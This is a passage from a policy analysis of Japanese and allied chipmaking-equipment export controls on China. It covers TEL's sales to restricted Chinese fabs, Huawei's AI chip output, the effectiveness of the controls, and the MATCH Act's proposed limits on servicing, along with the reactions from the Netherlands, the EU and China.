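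Even the estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping its own without naming a source. Removing all 240,000 chips would lower Huawei's output only from 3.8% to 3.3% of Nvidia's. Huawei also plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). The design won't add to supply until someone can manufacture it.

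Epoch AI lists TEL as a supplier of machines that etch and fill through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in stacked memory. It describes TEL's etchers for this purpose as not subject to export controls. That conflicts with METI's May 2025 amendment, which covers such etchers, though some models may fall outside its thresholds.

### Imported, smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies can get more computing power than Chinese fabs provide. They still buy Nvidia chips when they can, and Washington has debated for much of the past year whether to allow sales of two models, the H20 and H200. According to Epoch AI, Huawei also bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from Taiwan's TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo.

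Renting is harder to stop, because the chips never enter China. For example, a Chinese company can use a data centre in Malaysia over the internet to train a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule scheduled for publication on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres abroad that supply large amounts of compute to companies based in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies.

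Equipment controls do not directly affect any of these channels. Huawei's small output is therefore evidence of how well the controls have limited Chinese manufacturing, but much weaker evidence of how much compute Chinese AI companies have.

### Are TEL's machines in China's advanced fabs?

The controls have almost certainly limited China's advanced chips and AI computing capacity, but the public evidence identifies customers more often than machines. The five leading toolmakers, including TEL, gave the House Select Committee sales data. Each had the same five restricted companies among its top 30 Chinese customers between 2022 and 2024: SMIC's Beijing arm, the memory maker YMTC, and SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, the last three of which the committee links to Huawei. A company counts as restricted here if it or a known affiliate is on one of three American lists covering exports, investment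 and military ties.

In 2024 TEL sold $1.23 billion of equipment and services to companies that were already restricted, which made up 21.3% of its revenue from China. Including companies that were added to the lists after their purchases, by February 2025, the share was 51.3%, or about $3 billion. ASML sold $2.98 billion to companies that were already restricted in 2024, and the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million.

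None of this implies that TEL broke the law. The House Select Committee on the CCP did not look for illegal activity and did not accuse any toolmaker of it. The $1.23 billion also may not have gone into advanced production. SMIC makes large quantities of mature chips, and the committee says its 7-nanometre lines are at another branch, SMIC South. Four of the five toolmakers also had other SMIC branches among their top customers, but the committee does not say which four.

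Two statements come closer to direct evidence. The committee writes that fabs in Huawei's network have used American, Dutch and Japanese equipment to build Huawei's chips, but it does not name the Japanese supplier or the machines. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis of the American bill on servicing, reports that TEL and ASML can still service tools in Chinese fabs known to make advanced chips, and that both keep full-time staff at fabs. A teardown like Ahmad and Wagner's can't settle the matter, because examining a finished chip doesn't show which company made the etcher.

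The rest is inference, though some of it is strong. An advanced fab needs coater/developers, and TEL has a near-monopoly on them. It is much less certain that TEL's etchers are on the 7-nanometre lines, because Lam Research, Applied Materials and Chinese firms also make etchers. The committee also warns that a fab could buy general-purpose machines for mature chips and move them to an advanced line, but it documents no such case involving TEL.

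### Have the controls worked?

Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made it much harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei to compete. The House Select Committee, which wants tighter rules, says the existing ones have had "some success", citing evidence that SMIC's advanced capacity has grown only slightly since the United States listed the company in 2020. Production figures support both assessments. Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's, and SMIC's best process in mass production fits half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process Nvidia is moving to.

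The controls' effect also shows in chip performance. According to Ahmad and Wagner, one of Apple's small, low-power processor cores is 20% faster at whole-number arithmetic than the Kirin 9030's best core, and uses 1 watt compared with the Kirin core's 4.5. Some of that gap reflects Huawei's design rather than SMIC's manufacturing process.

However, the equipment controls did not cause the whole shortfall. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and among the first to use its 5-nanometre process. It lost that access in 2020, two years before the broad equipment controls, when BIS barred foreign factories from making its chips. The ban on HBM sales came after the equipment controls, which made it harder for SMIC and CXMT to replace the lost suppliers.

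Critics argue that China has advanced through gaps in the controls and that the controls made it try harder. ASML's sales show one gap. After the Dutch government restricted ASML's three best immersion scanners in late 2023, Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero, but orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled in a year. That model can also produce 7-nanometre chips, though less efficiently and with lower yields. Ahmad and Wagner think the controls changed the problem China had to solve without stopping its progress. They add that SMIC is now licensing its two latest processes to Hua Hong at the Chinese government's direction, which makes sanctions on SMIC alone less effective.

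SMIC's finances are harder to interpret. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported that SMIC's fabs were running at 93.7% of capacity and that American sanctions had given it a captive AI market. In the next quarter, revenue reached $3.19 billion and profit more than doubled, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Industry observers told the paper that the shift to Chinese chips was irreversible whatever Washington did. But full fabs and rising prices are also signs of scarcity, and *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Pan and Baptista, 2026) reported that SMIC expects the shortage to last through that year. The revenue also covers every kind of chip SMIC makes, most of which the controls were never meant to stop.

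Huawei's rise from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million is weaker evidence for the critics when measured in compute. Epoch AI rates the new 950 at about 0.5 of an H100 and the older 910C at about 0.8, partly because its measure excludes the low-precision arithmetic that the 950 does well. Many of the 910C's processor dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Huawei is replacing foreign parts, as the critics say, but so far the replacements have been weaker or scarcer.

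China has made the most progress in replacing foreign equipment of the kinds TEL sells. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition machines at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may be slower and too few to replace TEL's quickly. Chinese scanners are still far behind. The controls probably sped up this substitution but did not start it. A 2015 Chinese roadmap already called for domestic immersion scanners by 2025, a target China missed.

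The stronger case for 2026 is that the controls have held down China's output, though that case may weaken. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. But under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at least 13 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

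### Why nobody can isolate Japan's effect

The American, Japanese and Dutch controls all arrived between October 2022 and the end of 2023, so a before-and-after comparison measures their combined effect. No fixed share of that effect belongs to Japan, because the American and Japanese controls depend on each other. Washington needed Japan's cooperation for its own rules to work. Without the American controls, Chinese fabs could have bought many of the same kinds of machine from Applied Materials and Lam Research, and Japan's list would have done little.

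Lithography also makes the effect of Japan's controls harder to isolate, because China had no EUV scanners before Japan acted, and SMIC would be struggling with multi-patterning even if TEL could sell it anything it wanted. Restrictions on TEL's etchers could make this worse by limiting how many wafers get through the extra steps, but it is impossible to tell from a low wafer count alone whether the fab lacked etchers, scanners or working chips. To separate the causes, a researcher would need to know which machines METI refused to license for each advanced fab and what the fab bought instead.

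## Why does the United States want limits on servicing, and how have Japan and others responded?

Export licences limit what Chinese fabs can buy, but they do little about the machines those fabs already own. TEL and ASML may still service machines in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, while American law bars their American rivals from doing so. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would bring Japanese and Dutch rules into line with American ones. As of 5 December 2026, it was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

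### What keeps a machine running

Chipmaking machines need constant servicing. Engineers clean and recalibrate them and replace worn parts on a schedule, and they diagnose faults in between. The MATCH Act's definition of servicing also covers installation, software updates, training and advice on adjusting the process. It applies to both in-person and remote work, so it would include talking a technician through a fault by phone.

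Etchers wear quickly because the plasma that etches the wafer also erodes the ring around the wafer's edge, the chamber lining and the plate that feeds in gas. In a deposition machine, the film also builds up on the chamber walls, and someone has to clean it off before it flakes onto the wafers. Coater/developers work under gentler conditions, but they need clean filters, nozzles that dispense an exact amount of resist, and hotplates that heat evenly.

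Poor maintenance usually lowers yield before it stops a machine. A worn edge ring changes the plasma near the rim of the wafer and spoils the chips there, while loose particles spoil others. The fab can stop the machine more often for cleaning and tests, but then it processes fewer wafers. Because the two losses multiply, a fab that processes 20% fewer wafers and also loses 20% of its yield makes 36% fewer working chips.

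TEL's regional sales figures combine new machines, parts and servicing, so they don't show what it earns from servicing in China. ChinaTalk says servicing tools in China brings in as much as 25% of an allied company's income. That is implausible for TEL, whose sales of all kinds in China were about 27% of its total in January–March 2026. The House Select Committee's figure gives a better sense of scale. It shows that TEL sold $1.23 billion of equipment and services in 2024 to Chinese companies that Washington had already restricted, and servicing must have been only part of that.

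### Different rules for the same fab

Since October 2022, Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA have needed an American licence to service their machines at advanced Chinese fabs. According to ChinaTalk, Japan and the Netherlands let their companies service machines that the companies would no longer be allowed to sell.

METI's control over spare parts for listed machines gives it some influence over repairs, but its ordinance does not restrict the repair work itself.

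American toolmakers have complained about this for years. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee, promised "a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers", according to the Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership*. The committee's sales data support the complaint, showing that in 2024 TEL alone sold more to already restricted Chinese companies than the three American firms combined.

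### How Washington moved from threats to a bill

In 2024 the Biden administration threatened to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American licensing requirements to foreign goods made with American technology, against allied toolmakers. BIS extended the rule to chipmaking equipment that December but exempted Japan and the Netherlands. The Trump administration raised servicing with both governments in 2025, but TEL and ASML kept their access.

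BIS has made no substantial change to the equipment rules since December 2024, and the administration has loosened some limits on AI chips. Members of Congress decided to legislate instead. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced H.R. 8170 in the House on 2 April 2026. Eleven days later, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced S. 4281, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

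### What the MATCH Act would require

The original plan appears in a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) dated 27 March. It would work in four steps:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, American agencies list the machines and the Chinese facilities it covers.
2. Diplomats ask allied supplier countries to adopt matching controls, including a ban in practice on servicing at those facilities.
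3. After 150 days, the agencies either certify to Congress that every supplier country has complied or name those that have not. They may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
4. If any country has not complied, the United States applies its own controls to that country's exports and requires an American licence for servicing, which it would refuse.

The draft covers every Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, and any facility belonging to five companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It also covers all Chinese toolmakers. Fabs that foreign companies already own and run in China are largely exempt.

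The bill would extend American jurisdiction to almost every modern tool, because it covers any foreign machine with any American content and any machine containing a chip designed or made with American technology. The servicing rule also depends on a machine's location rather than its type. TEL would need permission to service an ordinary coater/developer at a covered fab, even though Japan left coater/developers for immersion lithography off its 2023 list.

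Baumgartner then replaced the draft with a milder version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) reported that the original draft had alarmed manufacturers in the United States and abroad because it added new restrictions instead of only matching existing ones.

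| | Draft of 27 March | Substitute of 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Sales to covered facilities | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered facilities | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no set policy |
| Machines named for control across China | Immersion scanners, cryogenic etchers, cobalt deposition, and etching and deposition for through-silicon vias | Immersion scanners and equipment in two American control categories, 3B001 and 3B002 |
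| Chinese chipmakers covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, at sites already under American restrictions |

The removal of cryogenic etching matters to TEL, which, like Lam Research, makes cryogenic etchers. These machines cool the wafer far below freezing, which helps the plasma cut deep, narrow holes through the many layers of NAND flash memory. Under the substitute, TEL could still sell them to an unrestricted Chinese fab if no other entry covered them. It could not expect to sell them to a restricted YMTC fab, because the limits on those facilities apply to nearly every kind of equipment.

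The shorter list of companies also changes less than it seems to, because the bill still covers any Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips. Hua Hong's reported 7-nanometre production would bring the fab concerned under the controls even though the bill does not name the company.

Both versions also require American agencies to control equipment that no Chinese company makes in high volume at a standard comparable to the market leader's. This test could matter more to TEL than the named machines. TEL leads the market in coater/developers, so their status would depend on how the agencies judge Kingsemi, the main Chinese maker.

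ChinaTalk argues that the act would make equipment controls almost permanent, because no president could reverse them alone. But both House versions would expire after five years.

### The bill's progress to 5 December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the substitute on 22 April, by 36 votes to 8 according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senior senators planned to put the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Senate Democrats had just voted against opening debate on that bill because of its cost and the war with Iran.

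Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last major obstacle to the chip measures. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico's report of 3 December that he had signalled support for them for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists the MATCH Act among the three measures and reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them all. Congress still has to pass the defence bill and the president has to sign it, though Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

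Faisal reports that allies would have 150 days to comply, and that companies would need American permission to service restricted tools in China but would not be banned outright from doing so. If so, negotiators have combined the House substitute's softer servicing rule with a shorter deadline. PolicyRisk's summary of the Senate bill also gives 150 days. If the president signs the bill on 31 December, Japan would have until 30 May 2027.

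A licence requirement could be strict or almost meaningless, depending on who decides the applications. BIS could refuse every request from TEL to repair an etcher at SMIC, or approve them all as part of a trade deal with Beijing. ChinaTalk expects the current administration to do little beyond the minimum.

### Would Chinese fabs run down?

Supporters think the loss of servicing would do more damage than another limit on sales. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, argues that losing servicing could make Huawei's existing immersion scanners obsolete within a few years. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk expect unserviced tools to become inoperable within one year. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said of the equipment as a whole, "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips" (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026).

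It is hard to believe that advanced Chinese fabs would collapse within a year of losing foreign servicing. American firms have been unable to service them freely since 2022, and the House Select Committee says fabs in Huawei's network use American equipment, yet SMIC has since put a denser process into production. This evidence is limited because Chinese fabs could still buy Japanese and Dutch machines and have TEL's and ASML's engineers service them. If American, Japanese and Dutch firms all withdrew service, the fabs would have fewer ways to work around a broken tool.

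If TEL left China, most of the people there who know its machines would remain. TEL and ASML hire field engineers in China, often through Chinese subcontractors, and ChinaTalk expects the fabs to rehire them at higher pay. The engineers would lose access to TEL's software, its records of faults at other customers and its specialists abroad, but they could still replace parts they had replaced many times before.

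Finding parts is harder. A scanner's laser, for example, may come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Japan's Gigaphoton. According to ChinaTalk, the bill leaves open whether the two companies could keep supplying lasers after ASML stopped work. The House substitute is more specific. It prohibits shipments of nearly any item to a covered facility if the supplier's government does not comply, and requires agencies to consider lasers, power generators and wafer chucks as choke points in their own right. Enforcement would be more difficult because unauthorised suppliers already copy parts and Beijing RSLaser could replace some foreign light sources.

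The most likely result is a gradual decline that varies by machine. Each ASML scanner that fails would be a serious loss, but Chinese fabs could replace some of TEL's etchers and deposition machines with domestic models. TEL's coater/developers fall in between.

Critics reply that the bill would help Chinese toolmakers, because a fab that cannot count on repairs has another reason to buy from Naura. *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers* (Wang, 2026) already links China's support for its own industry to the fall in Japanese toolmakers' sales there. Owners of mature fabs might switch too, even if the new rule didn't apply to them, for fear that the next one would.

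Supporters of the bill can point out that Beijing was already pushing fabs towards domestic machines. The bill is also meant to slow the development of those machines by treating Chinese toolmakers as covered facilities, which would deny them foreign components. This answer is stronger than the appeal to fairness, because American firms would not regain any business if TEL lost it, and Chinese firms might take market share from both TEL and its American rivals.

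### What Japan would have to change

Japan has not adopted the American rule on servicing, and its licensing system would not fit well with the MATCH Act. METI refuses licences where it sees a risk of military use, whereas the bill would require a presumption of denial for almost anything going to an advanced Chinese fab. METI can also stop a part or a manual from leaving Japan, but it has no comparable power to stop a Chinese engineer from repairing a TEL machine in Shanghai.

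The House substitute would accept different laws with "the same practical effect", so Japan could pass its own servicing rule and keep METI in charge of the licences. If Japan did nothing, BIS would decide on licences instead, and TEL could face American penalties for ignoring its decisions. If Japan adopted a rule but American agencies found that lenient licensing had weakened the controls, the agencies would have to reimpose American controls within 60 days.

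The direct cost to TEL would depend on those licences, and its growing AI business outside China could offset some of it. Losing the trust of ordinary Chinese customers might cost TEL more, since they account for most of its business in China.

### Objections from the Netherlands and Brussels

The Dutch government has repeatedly objected. In November it called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026), from Chinese state media, quotes Prime Minister Rob Jetten calling it "extremely unwise" around 2 December. A week earlier, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen had insisted that the Netherlands must make its own export-control decisions. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, also voiced serious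 concerns.

A similar dispute arose in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to resume, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk considers the comparison weak, because Washington has negotiated over chip equipment for years and because the Europeans saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply. It adds that Japan and the Netherlands already tolerate American use of the Foreign Direct Product Rule against smuggling. But requiring American licenses for routine repairs by a country's largest toolmaker would go much further.

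### China's measures against Japan

China's embassy in Washington responded to the MATCH Act in April 2026 by accusing the United States of coercing others into a "technological blockade", and promised to safeguard China's interests, according to Reuters.

China has given a different reason for most of its concrete measures against Japan in 2026. Relations worsened in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. In February China restricted exports to Japanese companies, including a shipbuilding arm of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. In June it banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 20 more Japanese entities and put another 20 on a watch list. The official reason, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026), is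 Japan's "re-militarization" and nuclear ambitions. The entities named in *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (Liu, Ding and Xing, 2026) include defence research centres and a drone maker, but no chipmaking equipment company.

One measure does affect chipmaking. Since 8 September, Chinese importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to deposit silicon films, have had to pay customs deposits of up to 99.2%. Beijing says Japanese producers were selling the gas at unfairly low prices. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) places China's investigation of these sales among its wider measures against Japan and attributes the strain in relations to Takaichi's remarks, but does not connect the investigation to equipment controls. Tokyo protested and promised to protect Japanese companies. The deposits are provisional until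 China finishes its investigation, and they also raise costs for Chinese fabs that use the gas.
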